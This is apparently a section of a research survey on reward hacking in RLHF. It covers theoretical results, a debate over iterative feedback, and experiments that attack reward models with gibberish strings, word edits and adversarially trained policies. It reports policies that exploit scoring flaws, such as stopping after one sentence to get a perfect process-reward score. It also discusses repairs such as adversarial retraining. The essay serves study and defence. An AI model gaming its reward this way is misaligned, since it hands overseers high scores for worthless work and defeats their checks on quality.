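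The researchers therefore also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one they found scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model had a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ of writing it. Using it for 1% of responses would raise the average reward by 0.026 points and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model. With the same divergence, a policy could write only responses from the top-scoring one in 600,000. The KL penalty is effective against this string because the chat model is so unlikely to write it. The penalty would be much smaller for a fluent response that the reward model overrates.

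### Why true quality can fall

Neither light tails nor a KL penalty prevents overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality declines. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022 in experiments with best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. According to Mroueh, the score grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

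Mroueh's explanation is that the reward model's overestimates grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. If they grow at least in proportion to KL divergence, the limit on the gain in true quality must be reduced by a corresponding term. The limit otherwise grows only with the square root of KL divergence, so the subtracted term eventually makes it fall. The result assumes that the overestimates grow this way. It explains why a decline would follow, but it does not show that every reward model has such errors.

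Kwa and colleagues had to reconcile the decline with their own result that light-tailed, independent errors are harmless. They think the independence assumption fails, because a policy that seeks out errors may also pick up features that make responses worse. For example, if a reward model overrates length, the responses with the largest errors are also the most padded.

Errors that average zero at every level of quality can still undermine selection for high scores. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, quality is a standard normal variable, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses, those with quality between −1 and 1. The errors are normal with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, because such errors are much more common than responses that deserve those scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality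 of the highest-scoring responses approaches 0. The limit should be 1, because better middling responses need a smaller error to reach a given score. With either value, selecting harder stops improving quality, even though the reward model scores every excellent response correctly.

### Impossibility results without distances

Two theoretical works reach pessimistic conclusions about reward hacking without using any distance between inputs. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that on any set of policies that contains an open set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Roughly, a set meets this condition if it contains a policy whose probabilities can be altered slightly in any direction without leaving the set.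 The set of all stochastic policies meets it, but so do many smaller sets.

This is a very demanding standard, as an example with three responses shows.

| | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 1 | 1.5 |
| Response C | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that always writes B | 1 | 1.5 |
| Policy that writes A 60% of the time and C 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The proxy puts the three responses in the right order, so it would score perfectly on a ranking benchmark. But the policy that always writes B has the higher average proxy reward, while the mixture has the higher average true reward, which makes the pair of rewards hackable. Average reward is linear in a policy's probabilities, so unless the proxy is the true reward on a different scale, some shift in those probabilities raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*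 expresses this as a condition on gradients and derives the theorem of Skalse and colleagues from it.

The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies whose reward is within a small margin of the best contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. If the original policy gives every token some probability, the set of policies whose KL divergence from it is within any limit above zero also contains an open set, so the theorem applies there too.

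Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to the policies that a neural network can represent. It requires that the next-token probabilities can be adjusted separately after every possible beginning of a response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and responses of up to 400 tokens, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ beginnings. A network with a trillion weights cannot adjust the probabilities separately after each one, so its policies form a thin surface that contains no open set. The number of policies is also finite, because computers store each weight with limited precision. For finite sets, the companion theorem guarantees a non-trivial unhackable proxy, provided that the policies do not all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes every action in every situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this mild condition. The guarantee does not make a trained reward model likely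 to be such a proxy.

Whether reward hacking is inevitable depends heavily on how hacking is defined. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition counts every misranked pair of policies, including pairs that training would never visit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what a developer would worry about. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under a base policy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the example with three responses, the optimal policy for the proxy always writes A, which is also the best response, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has a theorem that rules out this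 kind of hacking for proxies repaired with feedback.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the number of possible situations is large. The paper models alignment as a conversation among several agents, human and artificial, who start with different beliefs about which of D states the world is in. An objective gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and the agents exchange messages until their estimates of the objective's average value nearly agree.

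Two of its propositions support the claim about reward hacking. The first covers agents with unlimited computing power who establish common initial beliefs in a particular way, then exchange messages that each shift those beliefs only gradually. In the worst case, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to D. The second covers agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi constructs a "needle" case in which two agents' beliefs differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, so any protocol of this kind needs a number of samples that grows like eᴰ. From this, Nayebi infers that finite sampling will systematically miss rare states where the loss is high.

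The inference about sampling agrees with the last column of the table of error sets, where rare errors take enormous numbers of samples to find. The propositions establish that people will fail to check some rare states, but they don't establish that a policy will exploit those states, because no policy in them maximises a reward. The needle would be a poor target for a policy under a KL penalty. If the original policy reached that state with probability e⁻ᴰ, always reaching it would mean a KL divergence of D nats. Since the objective lies between 0 and 1, the gain would be at most one point, so the best policy would always go to the needle only if β were below about 1/D. A policy that learns by sampling would have as much trouble finding the state as the overseers do. The worst case is more worrying when the policy can find the rare state by reasoning rather than by chance.

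Nayebi advises overseers to concentrate on the states where an error would do the most harm, because they cannot cover every state evenly. This advice would hold even if "inevitable" were too strong a word.

### Whether new feedback can keep pace

So far, this section has assumed a fixed reward model. Developers can instead collect new human judgements as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that this helps, but that the policy may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or may learn to trick them. A critic and a co-author of the post later argued over this point.

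The critic argued that RLHF with regular feedback doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model, only one that is right, on average, about the responses the current policy writes. If the policy starts to exploit an error, people mark down the bad responses, and the next reward model no longer rewards them. Each round of feedback allows a little more optimisation. On this view, poor robustness means that training requires more human judgements, but training doesn't fail. The critic added that larger models seemed to need fewer judgements.

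A policy that moves towards an error makes the error far easier to find. Suppose an error begins in one in a million responses, and each of three rounds of training makes it 100 times as common. People would have to judge about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it before training. After two rounds it appears in 1% of responses, so judging about 300 gives the same chance of catching it before the third round spreads it to every response.

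This works only if the policy moves slowly enough between rounds. Suppose people judge 10,000 responses and find no error of a certain kind. Errors of that kind could still make up 0.03% of responses. If the policy moves by 0.1 nats before the next round, they can rise to at most 2.8% of its responses. The limit is 18% if it moves by 1 nat, and 100% if it moves by 8.1 nats.

FAR.AI's author accepted that the main question for standard RLHF is how many human judgements training needs, but thought the number could be enormous. If correcting one error also corrects similar ones, a modest amount of feedback may be enough. If people have to mark down most adversarial responses one by one, the number could grow exponentially. Marking down these responses is an indirect form of adversarial training, and the author saw no reason why it should work better than deliberate adversarial training, which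 had left other models easy to attack. The author also expected training to need more feedback as it shifted from bringing out a model's existing skills to teaching it new ones beyond human level. Collecting new judgements is slow and expensive, so developers would be tempted to rely on the reward model for longer between rounds of feedback.

They also disagreed about the consequences. The critic expected a policy that exploits its reward model to be just less useful, and thought developers would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The author worried that even a temporary reward for bad behaviour might strengthen some part of the policy that later training would hide rather than remove, so the author suggested training a policy against the current reward model, collecting human judgements of its responses, and then discarding that policy. The developer would retrain the reward model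 on those judgements and start again from the earlier policy, repeating this until people approved of the result. The final policy would never have been rewarded for the errors found along the way, though the author expected this method to need many more judgements than ordinary RLHF.

Both sides assumed that people can recognise a bad response. The critic said explicitly that RLHF requires people to be robust to the policy, even if the reward model need not be. The author thinks the correction stops working once responses are too complex for people to judge. An overrated response could then make up half of what the policy writes without anyone marking it down.

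## Experiments that search for inputs which reward models overrate

Since 2025, several research groups have attacked reward models to test how easily a search finds responses that score far higher than they deserve. Some groups let the search produce any text, while others start from a given response and count the edits. Only the second kind of search resembles the attacker in the concentration theorems.

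### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model to produce strings that mean nothing to a reader but score highly. The chat model writes a response, and software replaces each token with another according to a fixed rule, so the reward model receives gibberish. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to raise the gibberish's score. One version of the rule looks up each token's number in a different model's vocabulary, and the other shuffles the vocabulary at random. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

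The targets were two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The one built on Llama had ranked first on *RewardBench 2*. For each of 100 test prompts, the researchers scored eight strings from each variant, an answer by GPT-5, and strings of 2,048 random tokens.

| Response | Llama-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
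|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The random strings scored low, so these reward models do not overrate all unfamiliar text. Finding the strings they do overrate took training. At first, strings from the shuffled-vocabulary variant averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5's answer. The average then rose to 43.78, so the reward model must have scored partial versions of the pattern somewhat higher.

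The score rose unevenly over the length of a finished string. When the researchers cut strings from the other variant to 1,792 tokens, the shortened strings averaged about 7 points on the Llama-based model, well below GPT-5's answers. The last 256 tokens raised the average to more than 30.

Random strings are the only text that exactly meets the theorem's assumption of independent tokens. If 1% of them score higher than GPT-5's answer to a given prompt, a random string is on average at most 69 token changes away from one that does. For the Qwen-based model, 1% of random strings scored higher than GPT-5's answers across all prompts, but these could all come from a single prompt where GPT-5's answer scored low.

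None of the 800 strings succeeded against the Llama-based model, so the true success rate is probably below 0.4% and could be far lower. The eight random strings for a prompt typically spanned 1.8 points, while GPT-5's answers scored 21 points higher on average. If the scores followed a normal curve that far out, which nobody can check by sampling, the rate would be about e⁻⁵³⁰. The guaranteed distance would then be about 740 tokens, more than a third of the string. So even here, the theorem may guarantee very little about errors that a search found easily.

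These results do not show that reward models make errors near natural responses. The successful strings consist of fragments from several languages, repeated words and scraps of code, so turning one into a real answer would require changing almost every token. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far natural text is from the nearest such string. They also trained the attacker without a KL penalty, which would heavily penalize an ordinary policy for writing these strings.

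### Editing a poor response until it wins

Tamber and colleagues used an attacker closer to the one in the theorems. They chose 100 prompts from *RewardBench 2* for which every model they tested ranked the right response first, then made up to 512 edits to each of the three wrong responses, trying to make it outscore the right one. One attack misspelled, moved or deleted words, and another used the reward model's gradients to choose token swaps. A third used word swaps suggested by a language model, which left the text more readable. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into the right response and counted any rise in its score as a success.

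| Reward model | Misspelled and moved words | Gradient-guided swaps | Suggested word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues' own, 3B | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.0% |

Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among the three Skywork models, the 3B model resisted edits best, and the 8B model was the most likely to reward an irrelevant sentence. Skywork's 3B model was also much harder to fool than the other 3B model, although both started from the same language model and neither had adversarial training as far as Tamber and colleagues knew. Skywork's training set of 26 million preference pairs may explain the difference, but the 8B model was trained on the same data and did about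 as badly as the 1B model.

The attack with suggested word swaps needed an average of 49 edits against Tamber and colleagues' own model, counting each failure as 512 edits. Without the failures, the average was about 46. These figures are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error, because a better search might need fewer edits.

Some of the successes may not be reward model errors, because swapping in plausible words, unlike misspelling them, might turn a wrong answer into a right one, especially when the search can make hundreds of changes. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that many single swaps of this kind may be valid in context, so a small rise in score could be deserved. They counted successes by score alone and did not ask people to read the edited responses.

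A weak search can also make a model look more robust than it is. Tamber and colleagues tested this on retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query, but did not repeat the comparison on reward models. They attacked the retrievers by misspelling and moving words, first with up to 128 edits and 64 candidates at each step, then with 512 edits and 256 candidates. The larger search raised the attack's success rate from 72% to almost 100% against an ordinary retriever, and from 9% to 78% against one trained to resist this attack.

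### Poor responses in natural language

Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write, from scratch, responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They call the method Adv-RM and take the disagreement as a sign that the target is wrong. People then compared these responses with ordinary ones, judging about 50 pairs for each method. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored one response higher but people preferred the other.

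| Target | Adv-RM | Policy trained too long on the target | Synonym replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward, 70B | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward, 340B | 79% | 18% | 18% |

The middle column bears most directly on premise 4, the claim that optimisation finds the errors. The researchers trained an ordinary policy on the reward model's scores for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and it produced successful attacks only about a fifth of the time. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues found that such a policy's responses were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. A search aimed at errors found them nearly every time in the same reward models, so how often training finds them depends heavily on the policy's objective.

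Each target had a different weakness. The 27B model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. These responses are closer to ordinary writing than Zhang and colleagues' strings, but not all of them are fluent. Attacks on the 27B model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. Adv-RM cannot find errors that the target shares with the second reward model, because both would score the response highly.

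Language models used as judges missed some of the failures. For the 70B target, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71%, and Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool the judges too.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, kept the search within plausible text. Their method, REFORM, takes a language model's most likely next tokens and uses the reward model's scores to choose among them. It finds underrated responses by steering a well-behaved model towards low scores, and overrated ones by steering a model trained on reversed preferences towards high scores. Each token is plausible in context, but the whole response may still be very unlikely. The researchers used Gemini to check that the well-behaved model's responses were still good and the other model's were still bad.

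The REFORM experiments used 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on two data sets about helpful and harmless answers. REFORM found underrated good responses more often than random edits or prompts based on known weaknesses did. For overrated bad responses, the simpler methods worked about as well. REFORM therefore mainly helps to find errors that training on the reward would not push a policy towards.

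### An error that a token search missed

*Reward Under Attack* used two kinds of search on the same process reward models for mathematics. The first added up to 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions to eight competition problems, which raised the average score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised scores on eight other problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The search raised the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model only from 0.29 to 0.35. On a Qwen model of the same size, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

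The Qwen model looks robust by this test, but training a policy on its scores raised the average score to 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote a single sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, then stopped. This response scored well because a solution gets the score of its worst step, and a response that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step.

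The token search could not find this error because it had to leave the flawed solution in place, whereas the policy could drop the solution altogether. A KL penalty would also do much less to prevent this than to prevent gibberish, because a chat model often opens a solution with such a sentence and only stopping there is unusual. Even if the original policy stopped there once in a million responses, always doing so would add only 13.8 nats of KL divergence.

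A second policy, trained on the 1.5B Skywork model, raised its score from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The original policy averaged 0.25, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. Rewording had barely changed a larger Skywork model's grades for ordinary solutions. A test on ordinary text can therefore miss sensitivity to wording that a policy learns to exploit.

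### How far retraining repairs a reward model

Developers usually address this with adversarial training. They add the responses an attack has found to the training data, labelled as bad, or penalise the model when an attack raises a score. Tamber and colleagues compared several versions on their own 3B reward model. The table shows each attack's success rate, followed by the average number of edits, and the last column shows average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks.

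| Training against | Misspelled and moved words | Gradient-guided swaps | Suggested word swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93.3%, 98 edits | 95.3%, 94 edits | 99.3%, 49 edits | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| misspelled and moved words | 67.0%, 256 | 88.0%, 176 | 96.0%, 71 | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| gradient-guided swaps | 73.7%, 226 | 68.3%, 258 | 97.0%, 76 | 2.04% | 63.2% |
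| gradient-guided swaps, stronger | 30.3%, 403 | 42.0%, 382 | 89.7%, 140 | 1.04% | 62.8% |
| inserted sentences | 85.0%, 163 | 92.0%, 142 | 97.7%, 74 | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| differences between paraphrases | 92.7%, 128 | 94.0%, 118 | 98.7%, 61 | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| several of these together | 62.7%, 276 | 64.7%, 272 | 97.0%, 83 | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training against one attack helped against the others, but usually less than against the attack it was meant to stop. None of the versions in the table trained on suggested word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 89.7% of the time. Teaching the model to score paraphrases alike, which Wu and colleagues had tried as a remedy, did little against any of the attacks. The combined version left out the paraphrase training but included a method that perturbs the model's internal representation of each token.

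Greater robustness barely reduced accuracy on unedited responses. A model can therefore become several times harder to attack while making about as many mistakes on those responses, which matters for the argument from concentration.

Bukharin and colleagues repaired 8-billion-parameter reward models by adding about 1,000 of Adv-RM's responses to the training data and restarting training. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and the score on RewardBench had risen from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The whole procedure, including policy training, took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF.

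REFORM made its corrections to only 5% of the training pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the new reward models on responses with padding, repetition, misspellings or capitalised harmful words, changes they had not directly trained the models on. On average, the new models lost less accuracy than the original ones, though they did slightly worse on capitalised words. On unaltered text, they correctly ranked three fewer of 512 pairs on one data set and nine fewer on the other.

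Fixing some of a reward model's weaknesses does not always fix others. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of responses in which the worse one matches the better one in length and structure but has one flaw, such as invented authority or missing caveats. They tested eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. For each model, they picked three or four kinds of flaw it handled badly and edited its final layer to make it less sensitive to the features that had fooled it. Averaged over the eight models, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 62% to 86% on the chosen flaws, but only from 80% to 81% on the others. Fine-tuning on examples of the chosen flaws instead gave 70% on those flaws and 82% on the others. The experiment used fixed pairs and did not include a search for new inputs that fool the edited models.

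Two other papers from the second half of 2026 report successful repairs. *RewardExplainer* used 50 pairs of responses to identify six likely weaknesses in a 7-billion-parameter model, including a preference for redundant detail and polished language. Fine-tuning on such findings improved three reward models on two tests of bias. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* searched for varied ways to raise the scores of mathematics solutions. After repair, the number of strict exploits found on one set of problems fell to zero.

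The *Quality-Diversity* paper also shows that such counts depend on how an error is defined. On a set of school mathematics problems, the exploit rate was 16.8% when any rise in score counted as an exploit and 2.8% when the score had to rise by more than 0.2.

### Training policies on the repaired models

A reward model repaired to withstand an attack may still fail when a new policy is trained against it. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on repaired reward models kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones. In their simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the repair only slightly raised the best quality a policy reached. Its main benefit was that quality fell less when training went on too long.

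Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies on either an ordinary or an adversarially trained reward model, with a KL penalty, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two penalties, policies trained on the adversarially trained model won 46% of comparisons and lost 43%. With the stronger penalty, they won 46% and lost 40%. They also tended to stay closer to the original policy.

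With the weaker KL penalty, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model also beat the untrained model, winning 56% of comparisons and losing 39%. Tamber and colleagues did not report how easily edits fool this 8B reward model, but edits fooled the 3B version more than 93% of the time. If the 8B model is similarly easy to fool, a reward model can be very easy to attack and still improve a policy under a KL penalty.

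Answers were about as harmless with REFORM's reward models as with the originals, or slightly more so. This held for best-of-16 sampling and for two methods of training a policy.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) had a less encouraging result. It recorded the behaviours that a policy had exploited, together with responses that showed them, and used both to train a new reward model. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. When a new policy trained against it, the policy's scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, as had happened with the old reward model. Most of the behaviours that the new policy exploited were different from those that the first policy had exploited.

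This does not contradict Adv-RM's success after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues tested their repair by running the same kind of attack again, which can find only errors on which two reward models disagree. In the October paper, by contrast, an ordinary policy searched for any response that raised the score. Bukharin and colleagues also found that their repair delayed overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

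It is hard to infer from that paper how many exploits remain. If two searches of the same reward model found mostly different exploits, there would probably be many more that neither had found. But the paper's second search attacked a model that had just learned to avoid the first set, so the exploits would probably have differed somewhat anyway. Training several policies on the same reward model and comparing what they exploit would give a better estimate.

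### Whether the results point to a floor

If an inevitability theorem limited the distance from a typical response to the nearest error, better training could increase that distance up to the limit, but going further would require a lower base error. Attack success rates cannot reveal such a limit, because with enough edits an attacker can turn any wrong response into one that is better than the benchmark's right response. Even a perfect reward model would then rank the edited response first.

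The number of edits needed is more informative. Tamber and colleagues trained against gradient-guided swaps at three increasing strengths. The average number of gradient-guided swaps needed rose from 94 without this training to 119, 258 and 382. The average for suggested word swaps rose from 49 to 52, 76 and 140. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed between 62.7% and 63.3% throughout. The measured distance therefore grew roughly three- to fourfold with no noticeable change in the base error, which would be unexpected if the original model had already been at the limit.

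A limit could still exist at greater distances. This experiment would have trouble detecting one, because it counts every failed search as 512 edits, which caps the average at 512 however robust the model becomes. The measured distances could also shrink under a stronger search, as the retriever's protection did. Only a proof can establish that no error lies within a given distance, as the certified radius calculated by Chen and colleagues does for safety detectors. None of these attack experiments includes such a proof or estimates how concentrated the responses are, so they provide no theoretical limit to compare with the number of edits.

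Tamber and colleagues stress that no method made any of their models perfectly robust. Pathmanathan and Huang doubt that anyone could generate every failure as text, and think strong guarantees would have to apply to a model's internal representations instead. Both observations are compatible with a theoretical limit, but could also be true without one. The same is true of the new exploits in the October paper, since they could all be far from ordinary responses.
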